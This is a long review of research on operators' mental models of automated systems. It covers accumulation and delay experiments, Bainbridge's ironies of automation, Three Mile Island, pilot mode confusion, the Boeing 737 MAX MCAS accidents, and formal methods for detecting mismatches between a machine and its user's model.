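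Kirlik built a computer model that performed the task using information and controls similar to the crews'. *Process model of skilled human performance in a dynamic uncertain environment*, by Kirlik, Miller and Jagacinski, explains that the model's "perceptual system" weighs the cues on the display and converts them directly into values for how appropriate different actions are. A person working this way would see that a place was worth searching without first reasoning through a chain of consequences. Vicente and Rasmussen report that the model needed deliberate reasoning only in the rare cases when the available information did not single out one action.

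The model performed as well as the most skilled crews. With different settings, it also approximately reproduced the behaviour of three crews that varied in size and experience. *The Organization of Perception And Action in Complex Control Skills* (Miller and Jagacinski, 1989), which consists largely of Kirlik's dissertation, presents these results as demonstrating that perception and action, with very little deliberation, can produce skilled supervisory control. But the crews may have reached the same decisions in another way.

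Crews in the task also did not have to detect, diagnose or repair failed components, which is a large part of many operators' work, so Kirlik could not study how people deal with novel or rare events. The psychologist Gary Klein studied unusual events by interviewing experts in firefighting, military operations and engineering design about more than a hundred difficult decisions. Vicente and Rasmussen recount that even in these cases, the experts often recognised a plausible course of action without listing and comparing options.

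Kirlik's and Klein's results suggest that skilled people can manage with little explicit reasoning when their surroundings contain good cues. The firefighters Klein interviewed could often see much of what they were dealing with, but a process operator usually sees only what the designers chose to measure and display. The results therefore give no reason to expect the same success from an operator whose display leaves out the variable that matters.

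### Making one's own aids

Operators can also change the information they have to work with. In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000) studied how operators at two nuclear plants monitored the plant during normal operation. The panels were busy, and the operators' main difficulty was picking out the changes that mattered from the many that did not, rather than noticing a faint abnormal sign on a quiet panel.

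The operators found ways to make monitoring easier. They left the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to watch it, or put a note beside an instrument. They marked paper charts to show where a value had started, and adjusted the scale of a graph so that a small change would be visible. Some changed the limits of an alarm, which was meant to detect faults, so that it would go off when a slowly changing quantity reached a level they cared about.

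The aids operators make for themselves are external representations, meaning things outside the head that carry information a person reasons with. They make information easier to get and reduce the load on memory. An operator can see an open door at a glance, and a mark on a chart will not fade over a twelve-hour shift. To make such an aid, the operator has to know in advance which quantity will matter and what change in it would be significant. Self-made aids therefore store the results of a mental model, as well as letting operators do without one.

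Most of these aids rearrange information the interface already provides, so they cannot show what it leaves out. A written running total for the tank with no gauge would leave the operator less to remember, but it would not account for the leak.

Home-made aids also depend on an interface that operators can alter. On a panel of separate instruments, operators can leave doors open and write on surfaces. On a computer screen, they can improvise only if the designers have allowed for it, for example by letting them add notes, set their own alarms or rearrange the display. Aids can also become misleading. A note that was useful at noon may be wrong by evening, and a colleague taking over the shift may not know why the recorder door is open.

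### Does the interface force a choice?

The interface encourages much of this behaviour without forcing it. Gray and Fu distinguish between hard constraints, which determine what a person can do with a device, and soft constraints, which make some possible methods more likely than others. A cash machine imposes a hard constraint by not paying out until the customer has entered a number. The grey boxes imposed a soft constraint, since students could have uncovered every detail every time and would have made fewer mistakes by doing so. Gray and colleagues add that training or a deliberate policy can override a soft constraint, so a plant could in principle require its operators to look up a critical value instead of relying on memory.

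A hidden variable constrains the operator more, because looking harder won't reveal it. Even then, the operator needs to estimate it only if their goal depends on it. For example, an operator who must keep a tank with no gauge between 40 and 80 litres has to estimate its contents, while one who only tries to keep the valve settings looking normal can work without an estimate, though the tank may overflow.

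How operators are likely to respond therefore depends partly on the kind of restriction they face. When information is available but slow to reach, whether they look it up or rely on memory depends largely on how long looking takes and how strong the memory is. When the information is missing altogether, they may not realise that there is anything to work out. A pruned fault tree has no visible gaps, and a misleading cue looks the same as a reliable one. Vicente and Rasmussen use "procedural trap" for situations like the one at Three Mile Island, where a rule that usually works fails without any obvious sign that its conditions no longer hold.

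An operator's response also depends on experience. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the way people work depends jointly on their skill, the demands of the task and how the display presents information. An experienced operator can recognise a situation that a beginner would have to reason about. But experience also gives operators more familiar cues to rely on, some of which may fail in an unfamiliar situation. Working conditions probably matter too, since operators need time to learn a process from its readings and permission to move an alarm limit.

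None of these studies let people choose freely among all the responses, so they don't provide a measured ranking. Together, they still support a weaker version of the claim that restricted interfaces make operators work things out in their heads. Hiding information increases the need for a good mental model, but it doesn't ensure that operators will build or use one. Because people tend to prefer what is quick and familiar, many will turn to deliberate reasoning only after the usual cues have failed. By then they may be facing a situation they have never seen, with little time to think.

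## Why does reasoning from a mental model go wrong?

Operators who reason from a mental model can make serious mistakes even when they are intelligent and know the relevant principles. Sometimes they leave a part out of the model or mix up two machines. Even with a sound model, they sometimes add up flows wrongly, forget actions that have yet to take effect, or lose track of a process they haven't been controlling.

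Norman described several of these weaknesses in a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, based on watching people use pocket calculators and other devices. People's models were incomplete, and their ability to "run" them was severely limited. The models were also unstable, because people forgot the details of devices they had not used for a while. People also confused similar devices. Some calculator users pressed the clear key several times before starting a new sum, even when they knew that once was enough. The extra presses took little effort, and they meant users did not have to remember which calculators needed them.

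Pressing the clear key repeatedly is harmless on a calculator, because clearing an empty display changes nothing, but in a slow industrial process a repeated command may add to the effect of the first. Experiments on accumulation and delay give some idea of how often people's models fail and how large the errors are, which Norman's informal observations do not.

### Accumulation

The operator of the tank with no gauge had to work out the level from the inflow and outflow. Many well-educated people cannot do this reliably. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008), which investigates why people find such problems hard, reports that fewer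 than half of the students got it right.

The main task used a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Participants had to say when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store was fullest, and when it was emptiest. None of these questions needs arithmetic. The number of people inside rises whenever more enter than leave, so the store is fullest when the two lines cross, at minute 13. It is emptiest at the end, because the area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it. Twelve support staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were asked only which area was larger, and all answered correctly.

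The 173 graduate students who took the full test at MIT had all studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% knew when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% knew when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, made by 29%, was to say that the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Another 17% thought the graph did not contain the answer.

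Cronin and colleagues use the term "correlation heuristic" for the mistake of assuming that a level follows the same pattern as the flows that change it. Suppose a tank's inflow drops from 12 litres a minute to 9 while its outflow stays at 6. The tank is still filling, only more slowly, but an operator who relies on this heuristic will think the level is falling.

To find out whether the graph was to blame, Cronin and colleagues gave another class a simpler version covering 12 minutes. The store gained 12 people by minute 7 and then lost 24. Each student saw the same figures in one of four forms:

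| Form | Knew when the store was fullest | Knew when it was emptiest | Wrong answers to "fullest" that picked the largest net inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% | 44% |
| Bar chart | 69% | 55% | 16% |
| Table | 54% | 45% | 3% |
| Text | 47% | 42% | 6% |

The bar chart may have helped a little, but the differences in correct answers were small enough to be due to chance. The form of the data more clearly affected which mistake students made. The widest gap between two lines is easy to see, and many students with the line graph chose it. Students with the bar chart or the table were more likely to say that the question had no answer.

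The experiment suggests that rearranging the flows does little good, but none of the four forms showed the number of people in the store, so it didn't test a display of the level itself. The result also complicates the claim that operators reason better with the relevant facts in view, because these students had all the facts they needed and still had trouble combining them.

Students did no better when the graph described a more familiar setting, either water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars, although the groups had only 13 to 18 people each. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, only 16% correctly said when the store was fullest. The experimenters told them which answers were wrong and let them try again as often as they liked, but 19% never found the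 right minute. Many were incredulous when told they had made a mistake.

In the simplest test, a store started empty, and every minute 10 people entered and 5 left. Students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Of the 37 students, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes the conclusion that people fail to understand accumulation, noting that earlier experiments all used graphs with axes, which may have concealed what people knew. The poor results with text and tables partly answer this objection. However, those versions still listed the flows minute by minute, which may have encouraged people to compare single minutes instead of asking which flow was larger overall. Some of the students who wrote a row of fives may also have misread the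 question as asking for the change in each minute. The experiments show that people often fail to infer a level from its flows when they see the flows in these forms, but are less conclusive about whether people lack the principle or fail to apply it.

### Delay

Operators have an advantage over the students, because they can act on a process and see what happens. But Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, noted that in some industrial processes the effects of an action may not show until hours later.

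When a system responds with a delay, its state includes actions that have yet to take effect, which the display usually doesn't show. For example, suppose a cold store is at 12°C and should be at 4°C. Each press of a button lowers the temperature by 2 degrees, but only after three minutes, so four presses are enough. An impatient operator presses four times, sees no change after a minute, presses four more times, and does the same again a minute later. At the third minute, the display reads 4°C and the operator stops. The other eight presses have yet to take effect, and they will lower the temperature to −12°C. To predict this, the operator has to remember the earlier presses and know how long each takes to work.

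In the 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleague Reichert built a simulated cold store to study this kind of problem. Andresen and Schmid's *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* calls it simple because it has one control and one temperature to regulate. But the temperature keeps changing when nobody touches the control, and it responds late and unevenly to adjustments.

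*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) tested airline pilots on a simulation in which a supermarket's thermostat had broken down and they had to bring the store to 4°C by hand. The pilots could see the temperature but had to discover for themselves how it responded to the control, which took effect after a delay. Almost 30% adapted to the delay by watching how the temperature developed, waiting before they acted and then making gradual corrections. About 35% cautiously made one small adjustment after another without allowing for the delay, and they were less successful at reaching the target. The others changed strategy partway through or swung the control from one extreme to the other.

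The researchers had expected pilots to be more used to delayed and partly hidden systems than the general public. Few of the pilots adapted, which suggests that such experience does not easily carry over to an unfamiliar system. They might not handle an aircraft this way, since they know how an aircraft responds.

Brehmer's experiments distinguish delays that people can see from delays they have to infer. The participant plays a fire chief who sends eight firefighting units across a map of a forest. Units take time to reach a fire and put it out, and the fire spreads in the meantime. The experimenter can also add dead time, in which nothing happens after an order, or delay the units' reports. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, write that in earlier studies people soon learned to cope with the travel time by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with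 dead time and late reports. They suggest this is because people can watch a unit crossing the map while the fire grows, but must infer the other delays.

Even with the visible delay, people did not learn exactly how long things took. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. A nearby fire needed one unit from the base, and a distant fire needed four because it would spread before the units arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They lost 5.7 squares of forest to each distant fire, when correct orders from the base would have limited the loss to four.

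The students had also moved nearly all their units into new positions before each fire broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move units in advance performed worse and failed to distinguish between fires that needed different numbers of units. Brehmer and Nählinder concluded that people were using a shortcut to avoid learning the delays. Sending too much help too early works well when the extra units waste little and do no harm, so it would be a poor way to dose a chemical reactor.

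### Small errors and large ones

Some wrong answers do much more damage than others, so the size of people's errors matters as well as how often they are right. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Brunswik compared judging an object's size by eye with calculating it. The people who calculated were exactly right more often, but some of their errors were very large. Those who judged by eye were rarely exactly right, but their errors were rarely large.

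The difference arises because the eye combines many rough cues, so an error in one shifts the result only slightly, whereas a calculation goes through a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the answer. For example, if a thumb 1.8 centimetres wide, held 60 centimetres from the eye, just covers the length of a fence post lying on its side 40 metres away, the post must be 40 × 1.8/60 = 1.2 metres long. Misplacing the decimal point gives 12 metres, a mistake that nobody looking at the post would make.

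Reasoning from a mental model, like the tank operator's calculation of volume from the rate of heating, goes wrong when an assumption behind it is false. The operator's answer would be exactly right with the heater at full power but wrong by a factor of two at half power, and the operator would not know it. Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish slips, in which a person carries out a sound intention badly, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Clear labels and a sensible layout reduce slips, but they do not stop an operator from confidently carrying out a plan based on a faulty inference.

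Brunswik's comparison used a task that favors perception, so it does not show that perception is better in general. People have a lifetime of practice at judging size by eye, and the cues they need are in front of them, whereas an operator looking at a panel of numbers has no comparable view of a chemical reaction. For some purposes, the frequent exact answers that reasoning gives are also worth an occasional large error, provided that somebody checks them. Such errors are most dangerous when an operator must act at once on a single line of reasoning.

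### Being out of practice

Automation can make such moments rarer and harder to handle. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate the job, but leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something is probably wrong with the process, but the operator has had less practice than someone who controls it all day.

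Much of what the operator lacks at that point is "working storage", Bainbridge's term for the knowledge of the process's current state that a person builds up while controlling it. It consists of the results of predictions and decisions that the person expects to use later, not just remembered readings. A person running a plant by hand might know, for instance, that one tank will need attention in ten minutes and that a high temperature elsewhere is the harmless result of an earlier adjustment.

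Working storage takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from the automation has had no such preparation and has to decide on minimal information. A good display can supply current readings immediately, but the operator still needs time to work out what they imply, so even one who understands the plant very well may not be ready to control it.

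Long-term knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works. Theory taught in a classroom without practice is hard to understand and soon forgotten. The first operators of automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were relying on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

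Manual skill declines in the same way, which makes faults harder to diagnose. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who is out of practice may also cause these swings, and then can't easily tell whether they come from the fault or from clumsy control.

Telling operators to pay attention does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank develops a slow leak, an automatic controller will open the inlet a little further and hold the level steady. The operator sees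 a normal level until the inlet is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them regular practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the automation can shut it down instead of handing control to the operator, but this is not possible for an aircraft in flight. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

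*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's findings and on knowledge of working plants. It does not measure how quickly working storage builds up or how much worse an unprepared operator performs. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, people trained to control a system by hand later monitored it better, which supports the general point that people learn things from controlling a system that they don't learn from watching it.

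### Teaching people how a device works

Although people reason badly from mental models, Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, found that teaching people how a device works as well as how to operate it was better than teaching procedures alone. Their device was a panel of switches, buttons and lights. One group learned the operating procedures by rote. Another group first learned a fictional explanation of the device, in which it controlled the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek* and power flowed to them through a series of components.

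The group that knew the mechanism learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and carried them out more quickly. They were also much more likely to replace an inefficient procedure with a shorter one. In a second experiment, people had to discover the procedures for themselves. Those who knew the mechanism could often infer what to do, while the others relied more on trial and error.

In a third experiment, people benefited from the part of the explanation that covered how the controls and components were connected, and so which switch sent power where. General principles and background about the components added little. A model can therefore be fictional and leave out most of the physics, as long as it supports the inferences people need for the task.

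These results are good evidence against withholding explanations from operators, but the device was easy to reason about. Tracing power through a few components takes only a few steps, with no levels to add up and no long delays. Kieras and Bovair showed that a suitable model helps people with a system of this kind, but did not show that people can run a model of a slow process with hidden quantities.

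### Control without an explanation

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, came closer to showing that people can do without a model. Participants managed a simulated sugar factory. At each step they chose the size of the workforce, saw how much sugar the factory produced and tried to bring production to a target. With the workforce in hundreds of people and output in thousands of tons, the factory followed the rule

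output = 2 × workforce − previous output,

plus a random change of −1, 0 or 1.

Under this rule, the obvious strategy of setting the workforce equal to the target fails. Suppose output is 6 and the target is 9. Ignoring random changes, a manager who keeps the workforce at 9 gets an output of 12, then 6, then 12 again. Choosing a workforce about halfway between the last output and the target works better. A workforce of 7 gives an output of 8, and a workforce of 8 gives 10.

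With practice, people became better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Explaining the factory to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to give reasons for their decisions aloud as they made them.

Later work made this separation between doing and explaining look less general. Buchner's review reports that Broadbent, Berry and their co-workers identified several factors that influence control, the knowledge people can put into words, or both. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, compared players' results with their written reports and found that those who understood the game better also performed better. Bakken attributed the difference from Broadbent's results to the games' more complex feedback, which kept players from treating the task as routine.

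Berry and Broadbent's results show that operators can control a system well without a model they can explain, but those operators may still have learned something about the system. They may have remembered which workforce size had worked at each level of output. Such a list would count as a model under Conant and Ashby's loose definition, and it would serve well as long as the factory followed the same rule and displayed its output promptly after every decision. If the rule changed or the output disappeared from the screen, the operator would have little to reason with.

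## What happens when the operator's model and the machine differ?

Operators of real plants and aircraft can act on a wrong model for minutes or hours before anything clearly contradicts it. Unlike mistakes in the simulated sugar factory, theirs can cause real harm. The best-documented cases come from a nuclear plant and airliners. Engineers have also developed ways to find such mismatches by analysing a design before anyone uses it.

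### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost the water supply that carries heat away from its cooling circuit. The pressure in the circuit rose, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability*, coolant escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed a second valve on the same pipe.

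The control room had an indicator light for the relief valve. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that this light showed only that the valve had received a command to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. In state-observer terms, they read an input as a measurement of the state. The light looked the same whether or not coolant was escaping, just as the valve settings did for the tank with no gauge.

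The pressuriser is a tank that holds water with a bubble of steam above it. In normal operation, its water level is a good guide to how much water the whole circuit contains. Devanney explains in *A Little Background* that instructors taught operators to expect the pressure and the level to rise and fall together, and that the training simulator always behaved this way. With the relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell so far that water began to boil elsewhere in the circuit, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed a high level there while the reactor was running short of water. Frederick and his colleagues took the reading as a sign of too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

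Their training had also made a high level alarming. Instructors drilled operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, known as "going solid". Devanney writes that the simulator stopped if a trainee let this happen.

Other readings contradicted the operators' mental model. The pipe from the relief valve was hotter than normal, the coolant pressure was falling, radiation in the reactor building was rising, and water was collecting in the building's sump. Someone who suspected a leak could have connected these readings. But the operators had to pick them out in a control room where, a shift supervisor told the President's Commission, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. One of the maintenance tags on the panel hid the indicator light of a valve in the emergency water supply.

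The commission blamed equipment failures, poor training and operators' mistakes for turning a minor incident into a serious accident. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded more broadly that conventional control rooms do not give operators enough information to understand events the designers had not anticipated.

### Pilots and the flight management system

Airliners present a different problem, because the automation itself has many modes. A flight management system can fly a whole route that the pilots enter on a keyboard. Pilots can also choose a simpler mode and dial in a target, such as an altitude or a speed, on a separate panel. Abbreviations on the instrument displays show which modes are active. Some modes change without a pilot command, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or its speed becomes unsafe. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation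 is in one mode but it is in another.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the problem in three ways, starting with a questionnaire sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied (15%), about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had never flown a similarly automated aircraft, 54% reported such gaps, compared with 11% of those who had. The survey may overstate how common surprises were, because few pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to.

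In one account, air traffic control told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. Later, the display showed that the aircraft had reached the point where it should start to descend. All the necessary automation was switched on, so the pilots expected a descent, but the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time they worked out why, they were well past the descent point. When they started the descent, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

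Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots quickly picked up "recipes" for standard tasks, but in the last sessions many still had trouble with complex or novel situations.

Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built awkward events into the flight and asked the pilots questions during its quieter periods.

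| Result | Pilots (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Correctly described how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, without prompting | 4 |
| Predicted both of the main mode indications during take-off | 5 |
| Knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend | 8 |

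When a pilot pulls the throttles back to abandon a take-off, whether they stay there depends on a hidden condition. Above 64 knots, they stay back. Below that speed, the automatic throttle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. When asked about abandoning a take-off, sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did included the step only because he thought it was standard procedure.

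Sarter and Woods also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depend on the signal disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Pilots were also not always aware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

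The results show that experienced pilots have such gaps, which a survey of opinions could not establish. They do not show how often the gaps cause trouble in service, because the numbers are small and the experimenters told the pilots not to hurry. Display design was another weakness. Sarter and Woods described an aircraft that used one display for two kinds of descent target, so that 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees gives a descent of about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who mistook one setting for the other would descend at about four times the intended rate, or a quarter of it.

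### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in these studies had been taught about the modes that confused them, but some Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of one of the aircraft's automatic functions. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

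MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It acted if even one sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Flying magazine reports that Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training because it assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when it should not. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to play down the function.

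On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crew did not know about MCAS. The left sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The aircraft was in fact flying and climbing. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

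The crew probably suspected their instruments, because they asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed, and the captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain countered more than 20 nose-down movements with the thumb switches, but apparently never mentioned them to the first officer. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter the movements enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

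Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they later switched the trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

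In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed the hazard. The assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, were that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, would not need exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

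Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause this movement, so the control column did not shake and the test pilots received no warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". On the two accident flights, and on an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, the crews faced all these warnings at once. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

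Both the Lion Air pilots' model of the aircraft and Boeing's model of the pilots were therefore wrong. When the NTSB released its findings, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that they addressed the gap between what had been assumed about pilots and how the pilots responded, and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators know what went wrong, so evidence can look more obvious to them than it did to the operators. At Three Mile Island, the high temperature of a pipe next to the stuck-open relief valve was one reading among hundreds. Investigators also have to reconstruct what people believed from recordings and testimony. The Lion Air transcript records what the captain said, but it doesn't show whether he was fully aware of the trim movements he kept correcting.

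Accidents also rarely have a single cause that can be isolated. At Three Mile Island, the misleading light, the simulator, the fear of "going solid" and the crowded alarm panel all pushed the operators towards the same mistake. The accident can't show how they would have done with the same training but a light that showed the valve's true position. The 737 MAX crews also had to cope with missing information, a heavy workload and a frightening warning at the same time.

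The earlier Lion Air flight is the closest available comparison, with the same aircraft and the same error of about 20 degrees but a different crew. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it on again, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight, which landed safely. A poor model of the aircraft therefore did not make a crash inevitable, but the two flights differed in too many ways to show why the first landed safely. The captain's test with the switches also shows how an operator can learn about a hidden function by acting on it and watching the result.

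### Comparing the machine with the user's model

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a way to look for mismatches between a machine and the user's model of it. The analyst draws two diagrams of states connected by arrows, where each arrow is an event that moves the system from one state to another. One diagram describes the machine, and the other describes the user's model, based on the display, the manual and the training. The analyst then starts both diagrams in matching states, applies the same events to each, and records every pair of states that can occur together.

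The user's model can differ from the machine in three ways that indicate trouble. In an *error state*, the two differ on something that matters to the task. In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the user's model leaves out. In an *augmenting state*, the user's model includes a change that the machine cannot make.

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and its panel shows either FILLING or STOPPED. The pump has three states: filling, idle and cooling. If the motor overheats, the pump enters the cooling state and restarts by itself once the motor has cooled. The panel shows STOPPED for both idle and cooling. Pressing the start button starts an idle pump, but pressing it during cooling cancels the automatic restart and leaves the pump idle. A drain button works only when the pump is idle. The manual omits the cooling state. According to the manual, the start button always starts a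 stopped pump, and the drain button works whenever the pump is stopped.

| Event | Machine | Panel | User's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump is running | Filling | FILLING | Filling |
| Motor overheats | Cooling | STOPPED | Stopped |
| Operator presses start | Idle | STOPPED | Filling |

The last row is an error state. An operator who checks the panel will see that something is wrong, but not what, and one who presses the button and walks away will leave the tank unfilled. The row above it is both a blocking state and an augmenting state, though it looks harmless because the panel and the user's model agree. The pump can restart by itself, which the user doesn't expect, and injure someone who has opened it to clear a blockage. The drain button, which the user expects to work, will do nothing.

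A manual warning that the start button "may" start the pump would be true, but the operator still couldn't predict what the button would do. The designers could give the cooling state its own label and explain it, or make the button do the same thing in both states. Heymann and Degani later developed a way to generate suitable displays automatically, merging internal states only where the user does not need to tell them apart.

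Barshi and colleagues found the same flaw in the 737 MAX when they diagrammed its trim system. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the column, which triggers a switch under the floor that cuts off the trim motor. Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. The stabiliser moves the same way in both cases, so a pilot who doesn't know which system is moving it can't predict whether pulling will help, although the behaviour was completely predictable to the designers. Barshi and colleagues did this analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it doesn't show that a check during design would have caught the problem.

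### Searching every combination

The pump has three states and the user's model has two, so there are at most six pairs to examine. A machine with 20 on-off settings can have 2²⁰, or about a million, states, not counting the states in the user's model. Engineers therefore use model checking, in which a program searches every state that a system can reach. If the program finds a state that breaks a stated rule, it prints the sequence of events that led to that state.

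John Rushby, a computer scientist, applied model checking to pilots' expectations in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. His example was a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. A pilot sets a target altitude, and the autopilot prepares to level off there. As the aircraft gets close, the autopilot enters a "capture" mode. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves that mode and no longer levels off at the target, so the aircraft flies through it. Rushby described the autopilot and a simple version of the pilot's expectations as two state diagrams, and the model checker found the sequence automatically. An analyst can then change the design or the training material and run the search again.

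In 2013, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed research of this kind in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. They recommend these methods for finding failures that arise from unexpected combinations of conditions and human actions. A plain search shows only that a failure is possible, but a designer with a long list of possible failures needs to know which are likely. Bolton, Zheng and Kang extended the approach to include the probability of human errors in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*. The results depend on the error rates used, which are hard to measure for rare emergencies.

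### Testing what the display reveals

State diagrams suit modes and buttons. For continuous quantities, such as speed and altitude, the control engineer Meeko Oishi and her colleagues adapted the test for observability. Their version requires only that the operator be able to work out the part of the state needed for the task.

The train with only a speed display failed the ordinary test, but the display is still sufficient for some tasks. To obey a speed limit, the operator needs only the speed, represented by the row (0, 1), which is already in the stack. To stop at a platform, the operator needs the position, represented by the row (1, 0). No combination of the rows in the stack produces that row, so the display is not sufficient for this task.

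The operator may not know what inputs the automation is giving the machine. Suppose a train's display shows only position, and the automation can change the train's speed without any indication. Two readings a second apart then give the train's speed at the start of that second, but not its speed now. Oishi and her colleagues therefore distinguished what the user can reconstruct from what the user can predict.

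A stricter requirement for modes, called immediate observability, is that the operator can identify the current state from the present display and the events immediately before and after it, without remembering a longer history. The pump does not meet this requirement if the operator did not notice why it stopped.

### What the checks assume about people

All these methods assume an idealised operator who reads everything on the display, remembers it, draws every valid conclusion and never presses the wrong button unless the analyst has included that error. The pilots who looked at a display for minutes without noticing that its guidance symbols had gone did not fit this assumption. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites earlier evidence that people can look at an indication without noticing or understanding it.

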